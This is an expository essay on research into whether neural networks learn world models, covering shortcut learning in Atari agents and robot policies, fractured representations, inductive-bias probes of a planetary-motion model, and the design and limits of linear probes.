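Rajalingham and colleagues' networks tracked a hidden ball in Pong because they were trained to output its position. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked whether a predictive model could arise without such training. In their method, observational dropout, the agent receives a real observation with probability p at each step. Otherwise it receives the output of a second small network, whose inputs are the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's last action. The policy receives no signal indicating whether an observation is real or generated. Training adjusts both networks to earn more reward and never compares a generated observation with the real one.

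In one task, the agent pushes a cart along a track to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. A second network generates the frames the agent doesn't see. The agent could still do the task when it saw only one frame in ten, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw one in twenty. At one in ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that the next 20 frames will all be generated, so the second network has to produce something useful for quite long stretches.

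To see what this network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the world it generated, then moved them to the real task. Some of these policies swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly before it fell. In one generated world, the pole came to rest at a tilt. This error did little harm in the original setting because a nearly upright pole is easy to balance with an occasional real observation. The network had learned the harder part, which is swinging the pole up. When the agent saw real frames often, it didn't need a model and never developed one.

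They also give a simpler example of how wrong a model can be and still be useful. A rule worked out to balance an already nearly upright pole under randomly invented physics also balances a real pole, for a wide range of invented physics. The theorems on narrow tasks would lead one to expect this.

In a car-racing game, the agent could get round the track with 70 per cent of the frames missing. The generated frames showed the car shifting on the road in response to steering and bends approaching. They tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view, and once, after a long gap, they showed a bend that didn't exist. The imaginary bend is an example of an inner state that is wrong about the world, because the policy responds to it as it would to a real one until the next real frame replaces it.

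Freeman and colleagues built a place for predicted observations into every agent, but their third task showed that whether training filled it with predictions depended on the design of the network. In this task, an agent moved around a grid to collect apples and avoid fires, and saw only the cells near it. A step to the right should shift everything in view one cell to the left. One type of second network, which applied the same small rule at every cell, typically learned reliable shifts for only some directions. In the example they show, these were down and right, which was enough to play well. Another type, with no such built-in rule, produced outputs that bore no recognizable relation to the next frame. Its agents scored almost as well, apparently because the policy had learned to use those outputs as a code. In the cart-pole task, Freeman and colleagues kept the policy small, partly to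 keep it from learning such a code.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The two types of grid agent differed slightly in their scores, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are effectively identical. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and giving the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour on that grid. The same procedure also turns the activity of each inner neuron into a picture.

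One of the networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program randomly changed the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

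The neurons of the two networks produce different pictures. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and there are separate neurons for the outline and for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they varied only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because parts that ought to be independent affect one another.

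Two programs can draw the same face but have different internal structures. One paints an eye wherever a pixel's distance from the midline is between 2 and 4. The other paints one wherever x is between 2 and 4, and also wherever x is between −4 and −2. Changing a 4 to a 5 widens both eyes in the first program but only one in the second. A batting network could be fractured in the same way, with separate mechanisms for balls from the left and from the right. It would hit just as many balls, but there would be less reason to say it has a concept of a ball, since a concept is something a system can reuse.

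Kumar and colleagues say that the bred network knows the skull is symmetric. A more modest description may be more accurate, judging by the first eye-painting program. That program has no variable for symmetry, but everything it draws passes through a step that discards the difference between left and right. Its assumption of symmetry is tacit, like the reactive controller's assumption that a ball keeps its speed.

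Kumar and colleagues consider the objection that the trained network may be just as orderly, but with its neat features spread over many neurons. They think this is unlikely because the patterns are too disorderly. When they looked at combinations of neurons, or changed many weights at once in random directions, the bred skull still varied sensibly and the trained one didn't. This is fairly good evidence about these networks. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder pictures, and in trained networks with a more standard type of neuron.

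The cause of the difference is less clear. The bred network grew by small steps from simpler pictures, and people chose each step by eye, which probably favoured networks whose random changes made sensible new pictures. The trained network had a single target, and nothing in its training favoured sensible variations on it. The difference may therefore not be due to gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley had already asked, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether simply setting an objective does harm in evolutionary search. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture wherever a search has one fixed goal, but they don't claim that everything trained by gradient descent must have it.

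Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence that large models are fractured too. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but each time gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this to show that it used different procedures for different objects. It could also have used one procedure that sometimes received the wrong numbers. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain after the errors have gone, as it does in the skull. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

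The internal difference between the two networks can matter even when both draw the picture perfectly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention, and the changes to single weights support this. The difference should also affect further training, because a network in which one weight moves the whole mouth needs fewer changes to draw a smiling skull. It may even show up in ordinary output, because gradient descent made the networks match only on the pixels inside the picture, not at coordinates beyond its edge.

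## Changing the scene and watching what the system does

An easy way to compare the two skull networks without looking inside them would be to run them beyond the edge of their picture. Researchers often test trained game-playing systems and robots in a similar way, by changing something in a scene that the system handles well and checking whether it still performs well.

Suppose a batting network is trained against a machine that always throws from 12 m away at 40 m/s and flashes a lamp as each ball leaves. A network that swings 0.15 s after each flash hits every ball, and so does a network that tracks the ball. The flash is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right action in training but not in general. If an engineer unplugs the lamp, the network that relies on the flash never swings. If the lamp still works but the machine throws at 30 m/s, the ball takes 0.4 s to arrive and the flash-based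 network swings 0.1 s too soon. Repainting the fence behind the machine wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because neither uses the fence. The engineer has to suspect the lamp before choosing the right change.

### Breakout with a raised paddle

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained computer players on the ordinary game and tested them on altered versions with no further practice. Some were neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to win more points. When Kansky and colleagues raised the paddle by a few pixels, the best of these networks averaged 0.6 points a game.

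Their own program, the Schema Network, averaged 41.4 points with the raised paddle and 36.3 on the ordinary game. It learns rules of cause and effect about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and plans by working backwards from the points it could win. It needs a list of the objects on the screen, so Kansky and colleagues gave some of the neural networks similar information, an extra input marking which pixels belonged to which object. Those networks averaged 11.1 points with the raised paddle, so failing to recognise the objects probably wasn't their only problem.

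These results are suggestive, but Kansky and colleagues give no score for the neural networks on the ordinary game, so we can't tell how much the raised paddle lowered their scores. Some of the other alterations also tested more than knowledge of the ball. In one, a wall in the middle of the screen forced the player to aim around it, and a player could track the ball perfectly without having learned to aim.

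Another of Kansky and colleagues' tests was better designed. Six colours of brick earned a point and two lost one. In training the bad bricks appeared in random places, but for the test they put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side when it could and averaged 5.8 points, while the neural networks showed no preference and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with the extra input. Here the neural networks had trained until they stopped improving, so too little training is a less likely explanation for their lower scores.

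### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut in Pong that nobody seems to have noticed before. They had built agents whose decisions people can read. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and the second calculates relations such as the distance between two objects. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, then chooses the action. The Pong agent won by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for people.

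Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree at one moment in a game and found that the agent was choosing its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. It largely ignored the ball, although the ball's position was among its inputs. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, and over 100,000 frames the correlation between their heights was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

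To remove the cue, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The readable agents fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks that had learned from the pixels. Those networks had seemed sound because importance maps, which are commonly used to show the parts of the picture that most influence a decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

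Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, and that alone might disrupt the network. A second alteration avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball. This change also lowers agents' performance, according to a later paper from the same group, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

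Delfosse and colleagues then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the readable agent again. The new agent could play against the invisible opponent. On the ordinary game it averaged 17.5 points, almost the same as the old agent's 17.2, so the difference between them was not visible in those scores.

It is tempting to conclude that nothing in the old agent stood for the ball, but that doesn't follow. The number it used for the opponent's height matched the ball's height almost perfectly, and training presumably kept it in use because of that match. On Dretske's or Shea's account, one could argue that the number represented the height of the ball, with the opponent's paddle serving as a measuring instrument. When the opponent stands still, the instrument is broken and the agent is wrong about the ball. What the experiment does show is that the agent didn't get its information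 from the ball itself, and that it couldn't switch to the ball when the other source failed. (The hidden-ball Pong networks had no opponent to copy, so they couldn't have learned this shortcut.)

### Easier games

A player may do worse on an altered game because the game became harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore focused on alterations that make a game easier or leave it about as hard. They wrote more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by changing values in the console's memory while the game ran. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

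They tested several kinds of agent on 17 of the games and about 30 variations. Every kind did worse on the variations overall. Lack of training is not a plausible explanation, because most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames, a thousand times as many as Kansky and colleagues' neural networks had. The drop was smallest, about 20 per cent, for the readable agents that Delfosse and colleagues had developed. One deep network, IMPALA, still scored higher on average than expert humans on the variations.

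To compare the networks with people, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 players online and gave each one game. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, dramatically on 11. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. IMPALA's scores fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep networks did even worse.

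The study's design exaggerates this contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games because most agents did badly on the variations and the researchers expected people to do well. The people also played the variation last, when they had practised the most, and they already knew about things like traffic from everyday life. A person knows that a stopped car is safe to walk past, but an agent that has only seen moving cars has had no chance to learn this. Such an agent might have an accurate predictive model of moving cars and still fail to cross in front of stopped ones because it is waiting for a gap. Its failure would then be a sign that its model is wrong about the new situation, not that it has no model.

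Changes of colour hardly affected the agents that received a list of objects, since they didn't have to find the objects in the picture. But most changes to how the game worked still hurt them badly. Poor vision can't explain these failures, so the cause must be what the agents had learned to do with the objects.

### Robots that reach for the usual place

Engineers building robots to hit real balls have often given them an explicit estimate of the ball's position. The batting robot that Taku Senoo, Akio Namiki and Masatoshi Ishikawa built in Tokyo in the 2000s tracked the ball with high-speed cameras and used its measured position to guide the bat. Table-tennis robots commonly estimate the ball's position and velocity, and some pass the estimate to a trained policy that chooses the stroke. We don't need to change the scene to find out whether these robots have a variable for the ball, because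 their designers put one there. But a trained policy might not use that variable properly, as the Pong agent shows.

Many newer robots are designed without such a variable. A vision-language-action model is a single large network that turns camera images and a typed instruction into movements of a robot arm. It learns mostly by imitating demonstrations. Researchers usually compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which many of the models score above 90 per cent. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see.

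Zhou and colleagues also made larger changes. In one task, the robot's instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still fetched the dressing.

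The soup result is weaker evidence than it looks, because no correct action was available and a model trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples that end with the robot doing nothing. A robot that could locate objects but not tell them apart would also have taken the soup. The empty grasp counts against this explanation, because there was no object to locate. So do the results when Zhou and colleagues moved the target. Success rates for two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. A stronger model, π0.5, still worked up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to go to the old position even though the object was visible elsewhere.

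Zhou and colleagues also report that a robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when asked, but consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. A system that met Evans's generality constraint should be able to combine the two, although a long sequence of movements can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage success rates for four of the models.

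| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera moved | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Different lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Different background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Noisy image | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
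| Objects added or target moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The last row combines two changes that had different effects. Adding objects to the table made little difference to five of the ten models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target lowered success rates sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the usual positions of targets rather than what the targets are.

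The models do use their cameras and aren't just replaying a recording. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every image, success fell almost to zero. Three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded 43 to 67 per cent of the time when only the main view was black. The models may need the picture to recognise which familiar scene they are in, and the wrist camera to adjust the grip at the end.

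When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed, so its good results with reworded instructions may not mean that it understands them. If a scene always comes with the same task, a model can learn to do the task without using the instruction. Fei and colleagues then kept the scene and changed the request, for example asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object. This is better evidence than the swapped bottle, because the tomato sauce was on the table and the robot could have picked it up.

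Newer models do much better on the same changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time across all seven kinds of change, compared with 85.7 per cent for π0.5. When the arm started in a new pose, the new model succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for the older π0. Models of this type can therefore cope with some altered scenes. However, *ΔWAM* also states that its method doesn't by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the objects, which best test whether a robot works out where things are. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares each model's score with its own score on the unaltered tasks, a comparison missing from the Breakout study.

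### Predicting planets without Newton's law

Changing the task is another way to test a system, and a more direct test of whether it has concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a network trained to predict the motion of planets. The training data were 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions, and the network learned to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Kepler could also predict orbits well, from their geometry, before Newton explained them with a law of force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned such a law.

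Unlike probes that read a network's activations, an inductive bias probe measures only how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples.

The researcher first decides which state of the world the network might have learned, such as the ball's distance, and then invents a new task in which the right answer depends only on that state. For example, the researcher might toss a coin to choose the label for each distance, so that every ball at 6 m is a "yes" and every ball at 3 m is a "no", whatever its size or speed. The researcher then briefly trains a copy of the network on about a hundred labelled examples. After repeating this with new coin tosses and fresh copies, the researcher shows all the copies the same new pitches.

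If the network relies on distance, two balls at 6 m should get the same answer from nearly every copy, even if one is moving at 40 m/s and the other at 20. A baseball at 6 m and a soccer ball at 3 m should get different answers about half the time. If the network relies on time to contact instead, the baseball at 40 m/s and the soccer ball at 20 m/s will get the same answer from every copy, because both are 0.15 s away. The test can distinguish the two networks even if neither has ever missed a ball.

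For the planets, the state consisted of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies with a model that received the state directly. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

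They also asked the network for the force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three didn't include distance at all. When the program analysed predictions from a model that had received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

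One could object that the network had no way to know the masses. A light planet and one ten thousand times heavier can follow practically the same orbit around the same sun, but the force on the heavier planet is ten thousand times greater, so the force can't be worked out from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection. For the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was one. The masses then cancel, and the scaled force depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun, which the network receives as input. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from each orbit it would be tested on. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

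The five formulas are harder to interpret. A search program has to return a formula even if the predictions follow no simple law, and in that case the formula will be strange and will change from one sample to the next. The network's answers may therefore have followed no law of gravity, rather than five different ones.

The same test on the board game Othello gave some idea of what a network might learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept what it needed to predict legal moves, just as the reactive controller keeps the time to contact but not the distance.

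A network can do poorly on this test even if its activations contain the state, because brief training on a new task may pick up some other quantity that is easier to use. The researcher also has to guess the state in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the test measures something of practical importance, since networks that did better on it in Othello were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as working out which player had more pieces.

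### Other reasons for failing and passing

People who certainly have a concept of a ball can fail when the scene changes, as the astronauts did when they reached too early for a ball in orbit.

A machine can also fail because it doesn't see the object. If a batting network trained only on white balls misses an orange one, it may have failed to distinguish the ball from the background, or it may have a concept that covers only white balls. Supplying the ball's position directly would help separate these explanations, as it did for the Atari agents that received a list of objects. If the network then hits the orange ball, the fault was in its vision, and if it still misses, the fault is in how it uses the position.

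Success is just as ambiguous when the altered scenes resemble something in the training data. An engineer could add orange balls, slow pitches and unplugged lamps to the training, and the network would then pass all the tests described so far. It might have learned to track the ball, which would be the simplest way to handle them all, or it might have learned several shortcuts and a way to choose between them. Blüml and colleagues similarly worry that agents will be trained to suit their benchmark's variations as it becomes popular. But they think an agent that passed enough variations after training only on the original game would probably have learned what it was meant to.

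A tester can also rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Pong had been a standard reinforcement learning test for about ten years before Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent. They did so because they had built an agent whose decisions they could read.

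## Reading the ball from a network's activations

Unlike Delfosse and colleagues' readable Pong agent, an ordinary network has only unlabelled activations. But a researcher who knows where the ball really was at each moment can search the activations for something that matches. The usual tool is a probe, like the ones that Rajalingham and colleagues used to find the hidden ball in Pong. A linear probe for the ball's distance has the form

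estimated distance = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant c belong to the probe. The researcher runs the network on many recorded pitches, chooses the weights that make the estimates most accurate, and then tests the probe on new pitches. The network itself doesn't change, so the probe can only use what is already there.

### Finding the ball in Atari games

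Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) set up a standard test of this kind in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. An Atari console stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Anand and colleagues used annotated game code to work out which bytes held variables such as the ball's coordinates in 22 games. For each variable, they trained a linear probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. The probe had to pick one of the 256 values a byte can take, so an answer one pixel out counted as wrong. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

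| Network | Balls and other small objects | All variables |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Untrained | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Trained to compress and redraw the frame | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Trained to match a frame with patches of the next | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Balls are hard to find partly because they are small. When a network redraws the whole screen, leaving out the ball's few pixels adds very little to its error.

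None of these networks played the games. Anand and colleagues probed agents that had trained to play them for 50 million frames. Probes of these agents scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames. The Pong agent won by the maximum 21 points, but probes of its activations scored 0.09, slightly worse than the untrained network's 0.10.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the Pong agent may have had information about the ball despite its low probe score. The average includes variables such as the game score, which a player can ignore, and a paddle several pixels tall doesn't require the ball's exact position. The agent may also have been watching its opponent's paddle. An agent that wins every point must have some source of information about where to move, so a low probe score is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

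### A definition based on probes

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn the practice of probing into a definition of a world model. In the batting example, the world W is the actual pitch, and an observation function α, the camera, turns it into the network's input X. The network works in two stages. The first, f₁, takes the input to a set of activations Z, and the second, f₂, takes those activations to the output Y. The model M is a simplified description of the world, such as the ball's distance in metres, and a function φ gives the correct description for each state of the world, as a tape measure would. The activations contain a world model if there is a function g, the probe, such that

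g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world, at least approximately. Filming the ball, running the first stage and applying the probe must give the same distance as measuring it directly.

Both g and φ have to be simple. If g could be any function, g itself might compute the ball's position, and if φ could be any function, almost any activations would count as a model of something. Usually g is linear and φ is something a person can understand. The definition covers only models of state, not predictive models like those Richens and colleagues extracted from agents' choices. Giving right answers isn't enough for a network to have a model under this definition, since a lookup table could give them too.

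Some cases are trivial even when the function must be simple, so Li and colleagues add two conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Suppose a screen is black except for a white ball two pixels wide and two pixels high. Multiplying each pixel's brightness (1 for white, 0 for black) by its column number, adding up the results and dividing by four gives the ball's horizontal position. For a ball in columns 40 and 41, this is (40 + 40 + 41 + 41)/4, or 40.5. The calculation is a linear function of the raw image, so finding the position in a network's activations would show only that the network had not discarded it.

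The problem is harder with the batting camera. The number of white pixels falls with the square of the ball's distance, so the distance is not a weighted sum of pixels. Neither is the time to contact, which requires dividing one quantity by another. If a linear probe can read either the distance or the time from the activations but not from the frames, the first stage has done part of the computation.

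Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output. (They don't mean that it appears suddenly in training, as the word often implies.) Suppose the batting network outputs the number of seconds to wait before swinging. Adding the bat's 0.15 s gives the time to contact, so finding that time in the activations would be unsurprising. Finding the ball's distance or the kind of ball would be more informative if pitch speeds vary, because the baseball at 6 m and the soccer ball at 3 m require the same output. If every pitch came at the same speed, a simple function could read the distance from the output too.

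Whether the time to contact counts as emergent depends on how we describe the output. If the network's last step outputs only "swing" or "wait", nobody can recover a time of 0.3 s from "wait", so the time to contact counts as emergent, although the task requires it just as much as before. By the same reasoning, the hand-built reactive controller contains a "learned" and emergent world model of the time to contact, even though an engineer designed it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are relatively weak. Their definition can distinguish a network that models distance from one that models only time, but it doesn't exclude reactive controllers. They also define a causal world model as one that affects the output. Researchers test for this by editing activations.

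### Why information comes cheaply

A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has enough weights to match almost any 4,097 distances exactly, even distances chosen at random. A perfect fit on 1,000 training pitches would therefore not be evidence that the network represents distance, so researchers score probes on new pitches. This guards against memorisation, but a probe can still do well on new pitches for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

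A linear probe could read the time to contact from an untrained network. Each unit might compute a random weighted sum of the ball's angular size and its growth rate, and output zero whenever the sum is negative. Each unit would then respond to a different range of the two inputs. With enough units, some weighted combination of their outputs would come close to the ratio of size to growth rate, which gives the time to contact, over the range that matters. The time to contact would also pass the "learned" condition, because no linear function of the two inputs gives their ratio. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also testing a random function with the same number of outputs when the activations far outnumber the inputs. Anand and colleagues' table shows why such a baseline is needed, since the untrained network scored 0.44 while guessing scored only 0.14.

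The input can also contain more about the world than it appears to. Floris Takens proved that if a system's state takes n numbers to describe, 2n + 1 successive observations of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct it. Suppose a sensor measures only the height of a falling ball, and reads 1.951 m and then, 0.1 s later, 1.804 m. The ball's average speed between the readings was 1.47 m/s. Adding 0.49 m/s for the effect of gravity over half the interval gives its present speed, 1.96 m/s. The state here is height and speed, so 2n + 1 is five, but two observations are enough, and the calculation is linear. Because the speed is already available in the input, finding it inside a network trained to predict the next height does not show that the network discovered speed.

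A batting camera that sees balls of unknown width doesn't meet the conditions of Takens's theorem. A ball three times as wide, three times as far away and three times as fast produces the same sequence of angles, so no window of angles, however long, is enough to determine the distance. If a probe could read the true distances of balls of many sizes from a network with one camera, the network would have to be using something besides the angles, perhaps the stitching that distinguishes a baseball from a soccer ball. Such a result would be much better evidence that the network had learned something about kinds of ball.

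A linear probe can read the locations of places from a language model's activations. But Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words appear together in text already contain a rough linear model of geography, so it would take more work to show that the language model had learned its map in their sense.

### Testing the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language network, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

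On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, because the hidden layer added almost no accuracy on the real task but let the probe memorise far more. Selectivity can also change how a network's layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity there was higher, at 31.4 points.

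Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, but low selectivity can be misleading. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control, so the control mostly rewards memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own method scored 74.48 per cent on such a control. That score would have made it the least selective method in the study, although other tests there indicated the opposite. A control task partly measures how easily a probe can recognise individual words from the activations, which depends on the network as well as the probe.

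For a batting network, as for the monkeys playing Pong, one thing to control for is elapsed time. An engineer whose pitches all have the same speed can assign a random label to each moment after release. If a probe can learn those labels, it can detect elapsed time, and its success with distance is weaker evidence that the network represents distance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes sort activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into two classes, one of which is more common early in the reasoning. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only how far the reasoning had gone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same point and trained new probes on them. All 50 original probes did better than their shuffled counterparts.

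A property can pass such controls and still be irrelevant to what the network was trained to do. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help them. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for a similar network trained on mixed tenses. Most of the information came from the ready-made lists of numbers that the networks started with for each word. When these were replaced with random numbers, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

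Likewise, a probe might be able to distinguish white balls from orange ones using the activations of a batting network trained only with white balls. The pixels contain the colour, and nothing in the training would have caused the network to discard it.

### What a variable stands for

Stuart Armstrong proposes an empirical test of what an inner variable stands for in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. A variable V inside an agent is a symbol for a property X of the world, within some set of environments, if knowing V allows one to predict X well in those environments. One way to measure this is mutual information,

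I(V; X) = H(X) − H(X|V)

which is how much knowing V reduces the uncertainty about X.

By this test, what a variable stands for depends on the set of environments. The reactive controller's ratio stands for both distance and time to contact when every pitch comes at the same speed, but only for time to contact when speeds vary. If the environments also include falling balls and expanding discs on displays, the ratio is best described as the image's size divided by its growth rate. Armstrong makes a similar point about a thermostat. In ordinary rooms, its inner variable matches the temperature, but if someone leaves its thermometer in the sun or swaps the wire, the variable matches only the current in the wire. He also doesn't think that when two properties always occur together in a set of environments, there is a real answer to which one a variable stands for. Dretske or Shea could still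 choose between them by asking which one explains why the variable is useful.

Armstrong's measure, unlike Marstaller and colleagues', gives the highest possible score to a memory that copies the camera's frames, because nothing computed from the frames can carry more information about the ball than the frames do. Mutual information therefore can't show that a network has made information easier to use, but a linear probe can, because it succeeds only if the information is in a simple form.

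Armstrong later raised a problem with how to choose the variables, which is that one could invent a property of the world to match any inner variable perfectly. If a guard watches a greenhouse for intruders, the invented property might be "an intruder, or a mannequin that the guard would take for one". One could even sort the states of a nearby waterfall into those that occurred when the guard saw an intruder and those that didn't. Armstrong's answer is to use only properties that make sense without reference to the guard.

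The same problem arises inside the agent. A superintelligence given everything a person senses could estimate the temperature much better than the person does. Its estimate is a function of the person's inner states, but the person doesn't have that estimate. Armstrong concludes that we should choose the inner variable on other grounds and only then measure how well it matches the world, because the method fails if we search for the best match. Training a probe is such a search. Restricting the probe to linear functions limits the problem, but the best weighted sum may still be a quantity that no later step of the network computes.

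### Probability distributions called beliefs

Researchers can make the search less arbitrary by first working out what a good predictor should keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this for transformers, the type of network used in most language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move.

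In one of their examples, the process repeats a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin toss. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1 has seen either the fixed 1 or a toss that came up 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the chance that a toss comes next is two thirds, and the chance that the fixed 0 comes next is one third. Shai and colleagues call this distribution over hidden states a belief state. If η is the current distribution, written as a row of probabilities, and the next symbol is x, the new distribution is

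η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other while emitting x. The denominator is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

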